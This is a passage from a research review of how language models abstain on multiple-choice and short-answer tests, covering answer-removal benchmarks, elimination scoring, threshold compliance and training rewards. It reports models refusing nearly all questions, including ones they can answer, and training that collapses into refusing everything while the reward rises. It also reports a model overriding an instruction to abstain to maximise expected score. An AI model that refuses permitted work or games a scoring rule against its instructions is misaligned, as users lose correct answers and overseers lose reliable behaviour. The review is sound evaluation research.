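In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option in each with "none of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice for 68 of them. All six models did worse on the altered versions of those 68. The table gives the results for three models, and the other three models' scores fell by 26 to 37 percentage points.

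| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (93%) | 57 of 68 (84%) |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (96%) | 54 of 68 (79%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 (81%) | 29 of 68 (43%) |

Bedi and colleagues interpret the fall in scores as a sign that the models rely on familiar patterns instead of reasoning through each case. *None of the Others* (2025) had already proposed the substitution as a general way to tell reasoning from memorisation. The fall shows that the original scores depended on the right option being available. It is weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model that had never seen the questions but worked by comparing options would also do worse. In addition, "none of the other answers" is the correct answer to every question in the test, so a system that always chose it would score 100%.

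The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, performed best on this test, whereas training for reasoning had reduced abstention on AbstentionBench. The results may differ because a model that rejects the wrong options here still has to pick an option and give a final answer, which is what reasoning models learn to do. This is a guess, since the test covered only six models and 68 questions.

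### A penalty for picking a wrong option

The mathematics questions on which models did best are the basis of a stricter test. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, used the ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. They first asked each model the original questions three times. Then they deleted the right option, leaving nine wrong ones, and allowed the model to reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt listed the scores as 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. No model could earn the 4 points, but mentioning them avoided revealing that the right option was missing.

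A model that picks a wrong option may never have known the answer. Kim and Jung therefore also report results for only the questions the model had answered correctly all three times. In the main version of the test, the prompt included an instruction to abstain if none of the choices was correct.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Abstained, right option deleted | Picked a wrong option on questions it had answered correctly three times |
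|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 85.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 69.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

The first five models are within three points of one another in accuracy, but GPT-4.1-mini picked a wrong option about three times as often as Gemini on questions it could reliably answer. The last column allows only rough comparisons, because each model was judged on its own set of questions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the lowest rate, 8.6%, but almost a quarter of its responses were incomplete or unreadable and did not count. The OpenAI reasoning models and both Gemini models ran at low reasoning settings, so they might do better at higher settings.

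GPT-5-mini's working on one question shows how a model can calculate the right answer and still choose a wrong option. Asked for the sum of an infinite series, it correctly calculated 1.58198 both with the right option listed and with it removed. When the right option was removed, it chose 1.618 as the closest value listed. This is poor mathematics, but the test partly encourages it. The official answer was 1.581, which is also slightly off, so picking the closest value was the right strategy on the original question.

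The other example asks, in effect, how many people a group needs to guarantee that it contains either three who all know each other or two who don't. The answer is 3. GPT-5-mini worked this out again after 3 was removed from the options, and noted that it was missing. It then recalled a better-known version of the problem, with three mutual strangers instead of two, and chose that version's answer, 6, reasoning that it must be the intended answer.

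Under this scoring, guessing what the examiner meant by a typing error can raise a model's expected score. A right answer earns 4 points and a wrong one loses 1, so answering is better than abstaining if the chance of being right exceeds 1/5. Judged by expected score alone, a model that thought there was a 25% chance that the examiner meant 6 would be right to pick it. But doing so would still violate the instruction to abstain if no choice was correct.

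Kim and Jung also tried penalties of 0.5 and 2, but no model's rate of wrong picks on its reliably answered questions moved by more than 1.5 percentage points. Because a right answer earned 4 points, a model needed only 11% or 33% confidence, respectively, for answering to be worthwhile. The result therefore doesn't show how models would behave if a wrong answer lost ten times as many points as a right answer earned.

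The wording of the instruction mattered much more. The table gives the share of reliably answered questions on which each model picked a wrong option, with the penalty set to 1.

| Model | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure" | "If none of the given choices is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
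| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |

Telling Gemini to abstain when no choice was correct cut its errors by more than two-thirds, while telling it to abstain when unsure made no clear difference. GPT-4.1-mini did worse when told to abstain if unsure. This makes sense if rejection and abstention are different abilities. Once a model has calculated 1.58198, there is no uncertainty about the answer, so an instruction to abstain when unsure doesn't apply.

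Working out an answer before looking at the options also seems to help. When Kim and Jung asked for an answer with no explanation, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked a wrong option on 70% of the questions it reliably answered, up from 14%. The rate barely changed for GPT-5-mini, which can reason before it replies.

The failures were more common outside mathematics. On 340 MMLU questions from several subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 42% of those it had answered correctly three times, compared with 13% in mathematics. The two sets differ in their number of options and in other ways, so the subject may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is consistent with Tam and colleagues' finding that mathematics is the easiest case.

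Kim and Jung did not offer "ABSTAIN" on the original questions. Their figures therefore say nothing about false alarms.

### The same question with and without its answer

ArcticAbstain, the test in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, has 194 questions, each about a specific finding from a research paper on the Arctic. Each question has two versions. One offers the right answer, three distractors and the option "I abstain from answering". The other is the same except that a fourth distractor replaces the right answer. Because both versions offer the abstention option, the test can measure false alarms, in which a model abstains even though the right answer is present.

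The distractors must be false, because a true one would invalidate the second version. A language model wrote four to six candidates for each question by altering a number, a place or the direction of a change. A separate check kept only those that the paper contradicted under the conditions stated in the question, and discarded those that the paper simply didn't mention.

Eight models answered both versions three times at high reasoning effort. The table's second column is calculated from the published overall scores and may be off by about a point. The third column is the false-alarm rate.

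| Model | Right, answer present | Abstained, answer present | Abstained, answer removed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40% | 41.3% | 47.5% | 6.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57% | 6.0% | 8.6% | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 |
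| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 52% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 |

Astra abstained almost as often when the answer was there as when it was missing, so the fourth column alone would make it look better at noticing a missing answer than it was. The difference between the two abstention rates is a fairer measure, because a system that always abstains and one that never does both score zero. On average, removing the answer raised abstention by only 5 points. After correcting for the number of models tested, the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

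Ignorance could explain small differences between the two versions of a question, because a model that never learned what a paper found can't notice when that finding is missing from the options. But ignorance can't fully explain Sol's results. Sol chose the right answer 58% of the time when it was among the options. To score that well, it must have known about 43% of the answers, even if it guessed at random on the rest. It should then have noticed a missing answer at least 43% of the time, but it abstained on only 2% of the altered questions.

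When the correct answer was among the options, Astra chose an option on 37% of attempts, and about 90% of those choices were correct. When the correct answer was removed, Astra still chose an option on 26% of attempts, and all of those choices were wrong. Unless these were mostly questions on which it had abstained when the correct answer was available, Astra often chose a distractor when the answer it knew was missing.

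The abstention option may not have suited these models. "I abstain from answering" is a natural choice for a model that can't work out the answer, but less so for one that has worked it out and doesn't find it among the options. Offering both "I don't know" and "none of these is right" would let a model indicate which applies. None of these tests offers both, so their scores don't distinguish a model that rejected every option from one that was unsure and happened to abstain.

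### Scoring a verdict on every option

In elimination scoring, the right answer stays among the options, and the candidate strikes out every option it believes is wrong. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of ways to mark multiple-choice tests, traces the method to a 1956 article by Coombs, Milholland and Womer on measuring partial knowledge in exams. On a question with *k* options, the candidate gains 1 point for each wrong option it strikes out and loses *k* − 1 points if it strikes out the right answer.

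The penalty exactly cancels the benefit of guessing. An option struck at random is a distractor with probability (*k* − 1)/*k* and the right answer with probability 1/*k*, so its expected score is

(*k* − 1)/*k* × 1 − 1/*k* × (*k* − 1) = 0

Each random strike averages zero, however many the candidate makes. Striking nothing scores 0, and so does striking everything. More generally, if the candidate thinks an option has probability *p* of being right, striking it has an expected score of

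(1 − *p*) − *p*(*k* − 1) = 1 − *kp*

Striking an option raises the expected score when *p*, the option's chance of being right, is below 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of options. On a four-option question, the threshold is 25%. Error penalties for whole answers set a similar threshold, but this one applies to each option separately.

Suppose that two more imaginary models, E and F, answer four questions with four options each. Both choose the right answer on the first two questions and a wrong one on the last two, so both have an accuracy of 50%. They differ in what they strike:

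| Question | Model E strikes | Points | Model F strikes | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three distractors | 3 | One distractor | 1 |
| 2 | All three distractors | 3 | One distractor | 1 |
| 3 | Two distractors | 2 | Two distractors and the right answer | −1 |
| 4 | Two distractors | 2 | Two distractors and the right answer | −1 |
| Total | | 10 | | 0 |

The maximum score is 12. Model E was certain of two answers and narrowed each of the other questions to two options. Model F got two questions right by guessing, each time among three options it couldn't tell apart, and on the other two it confidently ruled out the correct answer. E would be far more useful than F for narrowing down the possible causes of a failed experiment.

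If a model strikes every option except its chosen answer, it scores *k* − 1 when that answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. Dividing by *k* − 1 gives 1 and −1/(*k* − 1), which is the old exam formula. Elimination scoring therefore adds information only on questions where the model leaves two or more options unstruck.

### How well models eliminate

Early tests suggested that language models were surprisingly bad at rejecting wrong options. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and several Llama 2 and Falcon models two-option questions on science and common sense. They asked each model to pick either the right option or the wrong one. Identifying one option also identifies the other, so accuracy should be the same on both tasks.

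Every model was less accurate at picking the wrong option than the right one on all four sets of questions, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Some small models did worse than chance, even after seeing ten examples. On one set of science questions, GPT-3.5's answers from the two methods agreed only 72% of the time, although it gave the same answer 98% of the time when asked again for the right option.

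The gap can't come from missing knowledge, since both versions of the task require the same fact. When Balepur and colleagues read the models' explanations of their failures, they found many reasoning errors, but also explanations supporting an option when the task was to show that it was wrong. They suspect that models' training text contains far more explanations of right answers than of wrong ones.

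Other researchers used elimination to improve answers instead of measuring how well models eliminate. In Ma and Du's *POE* (2023), a model first discards the options it scores as unlikely and then chooses among the rest. *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) presents a later, similar method. These methods are judged by how often the final answer is right, so a model gets no credit for eliminating three wrong options if it then chooses wrongly between the last two.

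*Check The Scoreboard* has the fullest recent results on elimination itself. It tested 31 models on 1,000 questions from each of three sets: ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 fields). One of its elimination scores is the 1956 rule divided by *k* − 1, so that a perfect score is 1. It separates models that accuracy can't:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Elimination score |
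|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | MMLU | 86.2% | 0.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | MMLU | 86.7% | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SuperGPQA | 46.9% | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SuperGPQA | 46.9% | 0.40 |

Given its accuracy on MMLU, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had an elimination score of about 0.82 if it had eliminated every option except its answer. It must therefore have left in many wrong options, eliminated right answers that it could have chosen, or both. These results come from a single run, but a gap of 0.18 between two models with almost the same accuracy on 1,000 questions is too large to attribute to chance alone.

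Elimination scoring changed the rankings more than a new prompt would explain. On ARC, its ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the original, compared with 0.93 for rewording the ordinary instructions and 0.96 for shuffling the options. *Check The Scoreboard* also tested whether models eliminated answers they had chosen under ordinary scoring. Within a family, larger models and those trained to reason generally contradicted themselves less, which is consistent with the narrowing gap that Balepur and colleagues found.

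A low score can have causes other than poor judgment. Llama 3.1 70B answered 89% of the ARC questions correctly but eliminated only 14% of the distractors on average. *Check The Scoreboard* describes this as reluctance to rule out options. But the model scored exactly 0 when asked for the probability of each option on the same questions, which suggests that it may have been failing to write its responses in the required format.

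Elimination scoring remains a research method. *Check The Scoreboard* reports that multiple-choice benchmarks for language models are scored by accuracy, and the earlier elimination studies it cites are experiments, not standing leaderboards. Switching a benchmark to elimination scoring would require only a new prompt and a new formula, since the questions stay the same. The method also has some precedent in human exams. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) cites a study in which elimination testing reduced guessing and anxiety but did not raise average grades compared with deducting points for wrong answers.

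Elimination scoring normally gives no credit for rejecting every option, so a model that strikes out all four scores the same as one that strikes out none. To reward a full rejection, a test would have to mix questions whose correct answer has been removed with ordinary ones.

### A different task, or a faulty answer key

Both designs can make a model look worse than it is, because many exam questions ask for the best option, not the only correct one. If a medical question asks for the most appropriate next step and someone deletes the best treatment, the second-best treatment becomes the most appropriate one listed. A model that picks it has arguably answered the question. A clinician accepted only 68 of Bedi and colleagues' 100 altered questions, which suggests how often the substitution goes wrong.

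Tam and colleagues give the example of a biology question about what to call an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The right answer is "a fetus". Without that option, "an embryo" becomes tempting, because it names the stage just before and the boundary between the two is not sharp. They excluded questions of this type but relied mainly on GPT-4o to identify them, and its labels matched a person's on only 72% of a sample of 200.

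People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the right answer. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% on such questions. A drop in a model's score is therefore not evidence of a weakness specific to models. The weakness may still matter to people who rely on a model for advice, even though students make the same mistake.

Small changes in wording can affect scores as much as switching to a better model. In Tam and colleagues' tests, a small Llama model chose correctly 32% of the time when the replacement option read "None of the above", but only 13% when it read "Answer not found". On one set of sums, Góral and colleagues tried six versions of the instruction to answer only A or B. Llama 3.1 405B objected to the options 43% of the time with the original wording and 80% on average across all six. A score from a single prompt should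 therefore be treated as quite uncertain, even when it is based on hundreds of questions.

The order of the options also matters, because some models favour certain letters. Test designers can control for this fairly easily. Góral and colleagues averaged over both orders of their two options, and ArcticAbstain randomises the order of all five.

Errors in the answer key are harder to deal with. One of Kim and Jung's original questions asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The official answer is 1:4, but the options also include 15:60, which is the same ratio. If 1:4 is removed, a model that correctly picks 15:60 would be marked as failing to abstain. Kim and Jung dropped 119 of their 1,237 questions, 72 because another option might be right and 47 because of problems with the official answer. They used ChatGPT and Gemini to help find these questions and made the final decisions themselves.

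The dropped questions were under 10% of the total. Gemini 3.0 Flash picked an option on 16.0% of the questions with a deleted answer before the filtering and on 9.9% after it. These figures imply that the dropped questions accounted for about 44% of its apparent failures. Kim and Jung dropped a larger share of the mixed MMLU set, 60 of 400 questions. Earlier tests that removed answers without such filtering may have overstated how often models accept wrong options.

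A faulty key can also turn a correct rejection into an error. Suppose the official answer to a four-option question is wrong and another option is right. Under elimination scoring, a model that eliminates every option except the right one should earn 3 points, but it gets −1 because it eliminated the official answer. If none of the options is right, a model that rejects them all on an ordinary test scores worse than one that guesses the official answer.

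ArcticAbstain may contain both kinds of error, because language models wrote and checked its questions and no Arctic scientist reviewed even a sample. Some of Astra's false alarms may have been justified doubts about the answer key. Its high accuracy on the questions it answered doesn't rule this out, because a model that abstained whenever it disagreed with the key would also have high accuracy. Specialists could check a sample of the questions on which Astra abstained every time to estimate how many of those abstentions were really mistakes.

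## Whether models follow a stated rule for abstaining

Astra abstained on most of the Arctic questions whether or not the right answer was among the options. An abstention rate alone doesn't show whether a model doubts particular answers or is reacting to a prompt that makes abstaining easy. Open rubrics can help because an evaluator can change the confidence threshold and nothing else. A model that follows the rule should abstain more at a 90% threshold than at 50%, and the answers it still gives at 90% should be the ones it is most sure of.

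*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, by the independent researcher Dongsun Moon, gives three requirements for following a stated abstention threshold. The model must have abstaining available as a reply, apply the threshold to its probability of being right, and have a usable estimate of that probability. A prompt that names a way to abstain meets only the first requirement, but it can raise the abstention rate by itself.

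### What one line in the prompt did

Moon tested small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from four families (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3). The twelve models were three checkpoints, or saved versions, from each family, taken at successive stages of post-training. They answered 500 short factual questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule, which states the threshold and awards the same amount for an abstention. Some prompts also contained the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average abstention rate.

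| | No rule | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, abstention fell slightly, by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 points without it, even though a higher threshold calls for more abstention.

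Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. Stating the 75% rule as penalty points led to 24% abstention, and two paraphrases led to 35% and 10%. Telling the model only to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, with no threshold, led to 55%.

With the line added, abstention was already at 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to rise as the threshold increased. But it didn't rise without the line either. Moon also tested other open models, four of which abstained between 38% and 66% of the time with the line. Raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

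### Checking the same question at each threshold

Averages can hide inconsistent decisions, so Moon also followed each question across five thresholds, from 50% to 99%. If a model declines a question at the 50% threshold, its estimated chance of being right should be below 50%, so it should also decline that question at 90%. A model that declines at 50% but answers at 90% can't be following the rule, unless the change in the prompt has changed its estimate.

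Without the added line, the checkpoints broke this requirement on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. These figures are only an approximate failure rate, because stating a threshold might itself make a model more or less confident, and some decisions may be close enough to flip with any change of wording.

Passing the check proves little, because a system that always abstains passes it perfectly. With the added line, the checkpoints broke the requirement on only 0.2% to 7.6% of questions, mostly because they declined nearly everything. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions, as if its chance of being right on each were below 50%. There was some basis for this, since its best guesses on those questions were right only 32% of the time, but it withheld about 150 right answers along with the wrong ones.

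### Giving the model the probability

A model may not apply the threshold because it has no good estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Moon tested this by supplying the estimate. The prompt contained a question, the model's own earlier answer and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%". In the same prompt, Moon then gave the rule and asked the model whether to submit the answer or abstain.

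A model that is 70% confident in its answer should answer under a 50% threshold and abstain under a 90% one. At 20% confidence it should abstain under both, and at 95% it should answer under both. Moon measured how much the tendency to answer fell from the lower threshold to the higher one in cases where the choice should change, then subtracted the fall in cases where it should not. A model that followed the rule exactly would score 1, and one that ignored the threshold would score 0. The twelve checkpoints averaged 0.037.

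A model that responds to the threshold gradually instead of switching sharply would also score well below 1, but probably not this low. A more serious problem is that Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own estimates about as much weight as the stated probability, so the test didn't fully replace those estimates. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18, and the Tülu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51.

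*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) had found the same contrast in larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one test, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so it was always best to refuse. On graduate-level science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the prompt presented the same payoffs as a gamble with no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time.

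The models could evidently work out the better choice but often failed to do so while also answering a question. Wu and colleagues therefore split the task into three prompts, one for the answer, one for the confidence and one for the decision. When a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, this raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31 points per question, which was still below the 0 that refusing every question would have scored. Putting the three steps into a single prompt helped little, and when the payoffs favoured guessing, the three-prompt method slightly lowered the scores.

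### How larger models respond

The main limit on Moon's results is model size, since none of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, leading commercial models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored no higher than a system that always abstains. The final versions of Moon's four model families did no better on similar questions, and none clearly abstained more at 90% than at 75%.

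*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results for models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. In its test, RiskEval, each prompt includes a penalty for wrong answers, ranging from 0.1 to 100. At 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models' abstention rate barely changed as the penalty rose, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were usually wrong. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

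This is hard to reconcile with Kalai and colleagues' findings. RiskEval gives a penalty and leaves the model to work out the threshold. That extra step may not explain the difference, because Kalai and colleagues reported similar results in a small trial that used penalties. The models and questions also differed, and no one has yet tested both designs on the same ones.

There is better evidence that models use their confidence at all when deciding whether to abstain. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option questions and recorded four models' confidence in their answers. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. A model's earlier confidence predicted which questions it would decline, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of other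 factors, such as a question's topic.

Kumaran and colleagues also directly changed the confidence of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its internal activity on 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting it made it abstain more. But they chose the 50 questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its answer and its preference for abstaining, so the difference may partly represent a preference for answering. They also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

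A model can use its confidence to decide when to abstain without applying the threshold stated in the prompt. When Kumaran and colleagues instructed models to abstain below various confidence thresholds, the models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Even a blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so a model that followed the rule would have answered every question.

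*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for its confidence, states the payoffs for answering and abstaining, and adds a reminder to be truthful and humble. It reports that this lowers the share of wrong answers among those the model gives. According to Moon, the *I-CALM* results depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. Models may respond more to the presence of a reward than to its size, which would reconcile the two studies, since Moon changed only the size.

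### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can also have software, rather than the model, decide whether to abstain. In Moon's version, the model first gives its best answer, and a second prompt obtains the probability it assigns to that answer being true. Because this raw probability is unreliable, the developer adjusts it using questions that have already been marked. For example, if 60% of the answers with a raw probability near 0.9 were right, 0.9 becomes 0.6. The software then releases the answer only if the adjusted probability is above the threshold.

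A higher threshold can now only reduce the number of answers. The table compares this method with the "I abstain" line on the same 500 questions. A right answer earns 1 point, and an abstention earns points equal to the threshold. The gain is the number of points per 100 questions above the score of a system that always abstains.

| Threshold | Coverage: added line | Coverage: outside threshold | Gain: added line | Gain: outside threshold | Gain: perfect selection |
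|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 2.5 | 9.2 | 23.7 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 11.9 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | −0.5 | 0.1 | 4.7 |

The outside threshold was clearly better at 50%, mainly because it released many more answers. At 75% the difference was too small to be sure of, and at 90% neither method gained or lost much. Both methods fell far short of perfect selection, which would release every correct answer and no wrong ones.

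These results depend on having marked questions of the same kind as the test questions. Moon calibrated the method on TriviaQA and then applied it to PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects. At the 75% threshold, it released 29% of the answers and scored 7.1 points per 100 questions below the added line. It also did worse than always abstaining, so fewer than 75% of the released answers must have been right, although the conversion had put each one's chance of being right above 75%.

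In the other direction, from PopQA to TriviaQA, the method was too cautious but still beat the added line by 10.4 points at the 50% threshold. A developer who calibrates on one kind of question therefore can't assume that the threshold will mean the same thing on another. Getting enough marked questions may be less of an obstacle. In a separate test on one OLMo 3 model at the 75% threshold, the method beat always abstaining with 200 marked questions, though not with 100.

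Wang and colleagues applied an external threshold to the confidence that models state in words, without converting it first. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models they list, but all ten still scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. The models' calibration errors on this test ranged from 47% to 85%, although Wang and colleagues say that models often "know" their own uncertainty. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero, probably because its average confidence was only 51%, so the threshold withheld most of its answers.

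### When training teaches a model to stop answering

If prompts don't make models follow a threshold, an alternative is to train them with one. The simplest method uses the penalty scheme as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can produce a model that abstains on every question.

Suppose that a model answers a question with probability *a*. Training changes the log-odds of answering, *v* = log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), with a force of

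*a*(1 − *a*) × [expected score for answering − β(*v* − *v*₀)]

The first term in the brackets lowers *v* when answering loses points on average. The second is a standard safeguard that pulls the model back towards its original log-odds, *v*₀, with strength β. But both terms are multiplied by *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. The safeguard is therefore about 25 times weaker when the model has almost stopped answering, which is when it is most needed.

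A model can collapse into declining every question only if answering everything loses points on average and the questions share part of the mechanism that decides whether to answer. Through that shared mechanism, errors on hard questions also discourage answers to easy ones. If the model decided about each question independently, it would learn to answer the easy ones and decline the rest. Developers can easily miss the collapse because the average reward rises from a negative number to zero, which looks like progress.

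GRPO, the training method that compares each attempt with its group, can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size, because in its usual form it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose seven of eight attempts abstain and one gives a wrong answer, with a penalty of *L*. The mean is −*L*/8 and the standard deviation is √7 × *L*/8, so the wrong answer's adjusted score is −√7, or about −2.6, whatever *L* is. A lone right answer gets +2.6. Once a model rarely answers, every penalty therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50%.

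The proof for complete text-generating systems makes simplifying assumptions that ordinary language models don't meet. But Che and colleagues also ran experiments on two language models, and report that within ten training steps the reward had made the models stop answering questions they could still solve.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* describes the same collapse under the other version of the rule, which deducts nothing for errors and gives a credit, *c*, for a fallback such as abstaining. In a maze task, a small model could try to reach a goal or retreat to a safe square. Standard training almost eliminated retreats when *c* was 0.1, but when *c* was 0.3 or more, the model soon did nothing but retreat. A language model trained on mathematics with *c* at 0.4 eventually abstained on every training question.

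### Rewards that keep a model answering

To prevent this, *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* keeps the same three outcomes but trains the model to maximise

(1 − *c*) × log P(right) + *c* × log(1 − P(wrong))

The logarithm of P(right) falls without limit as P(right) approaches zero, which puts strong pressure on the model to keep answering. A phrase in the prompt sets how cautious the model should be. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of questions. Right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so the model avoided about 23 errors for every right answer it lost.

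The result is less impressive under its own scoring rule, because the most cautious setting scored lower than always abstaining would have. That setting used a *c* of 0.8, so always abstaining would earn 80 points per 100 questions. The least cautious setting was wrong on 79.1% of questions, so it was right on at most 20.9%. This means the most cautious setting was right on at most 17.8%. It was wrong on 8.9% and abstained on the rest, so it scored at most about 76 points.

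The training formula may be part of the reason. If the model has a fixed chance *q* of answering a question correctly, and *q* is below *c*, the formula's value is highest when the model answers with probability (1 − *c*)/(1 − *q*). With *c* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.5, the model should answer 40% of the time, whereas under a threshold rule it would always abstain. The formula avoids the collapse partly because it allows some answers that the threshold would rule out.

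Caution doesn't always reduce the number of right answers. In Minesweeper, giving a model partial credit during training for unfinished games in which no mine went off raised the share of completed games from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut the share lost to mines from 17.0% to 6.0%. On AbstentionBench, the most cautious setting of the mathematics model had an average F1 of 0.68, against 0.59 for a standard model of the same size. But a system that always abstained would get about 0.62, so the mathematics model could have scored 0.68 while abstaining on many questions it should have answered.

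Che and colleagues recommend not training models to abstain at all. The model always gives an answer and a confidence, training rewards both, and a threshold is used later to select which answers to release. Because the model never learns to withhold answers, training doesn't push it to stop answering. The two parts of the reward still need the right balance. Tan and colleagues tried several versions of the reward on Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model. The table gives its post-training accuracy on easy questions from three data sets and on hard questions from one of them.

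| Reward | BigMath, easy | DeepMath, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95% | 53% | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 95% | 51% | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 95% | 0% | 53% | 10% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the single Brier penalty, the model kept nearly all its right answers, and its confidence became much better calibrated. Doubling the penalty did no harm on easy BigMath questions, but it removed about a sixth of the right answers on easy HotpotQA-Modified questions and all of them on DeepMath. By the end of training, the model might reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Difficulty can't fully explain where the collapse occurred, because the model lost only half its right answers on the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions, where its accuracy was lowest to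 begin with.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the reward for abstaining by question. It starts from the penalty scheme with *L* at 1 and has the model try each question eight times. If a fraction *p* of the model's answers are right, not counting abstentions, the method adds 1 − 2*p* to the adjusted score of each abstention. With one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, *p* is 1/6, so each abstention gains 2/3 of a point. If every answer is right, each abstention loses one point. If the model abstains all eight times, *p* is undefined and the method makes no correction, so it can't get the model to start answering that question again.

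TIAR improved only slightly on the fixed reward. It had a higher F1 on 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 subsets, and a method with no real advantage would do at least that well about a third of the time. Its accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the fixed reward, so there is little sign of extra false alarms. F1 and accuracy both collapsed when the correction was set to 30% of its full strength, which suggests that training was unstable. Each result comes from a single training run. The same small Llama model judged the replies in training and testing, so TIAR could have learned some of that judge's quirks.

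Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 to follow a stated threshold by training it on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it hadn't seen, where it should have answered more. At 75%, it withheld about 94% of the correct answers that an external threshold would have released. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at 75% from 1% to over 93%.

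Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model answer less as the threshold rose, but adding the same sentence still made it answer again. These were small experiments, mostly on one model, and they don't show that training can't work. Moon cites Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who trained a separate model for each penalty and did better than a threshold applied outside the model when penalties were high.

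### How the grader can change the conclusion

Moon graded the replies both with a language model and with a simpler program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure". For prompts without the added line, the program missed nearly all the abstentions that the language model found in replies from OLMo 2, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3.

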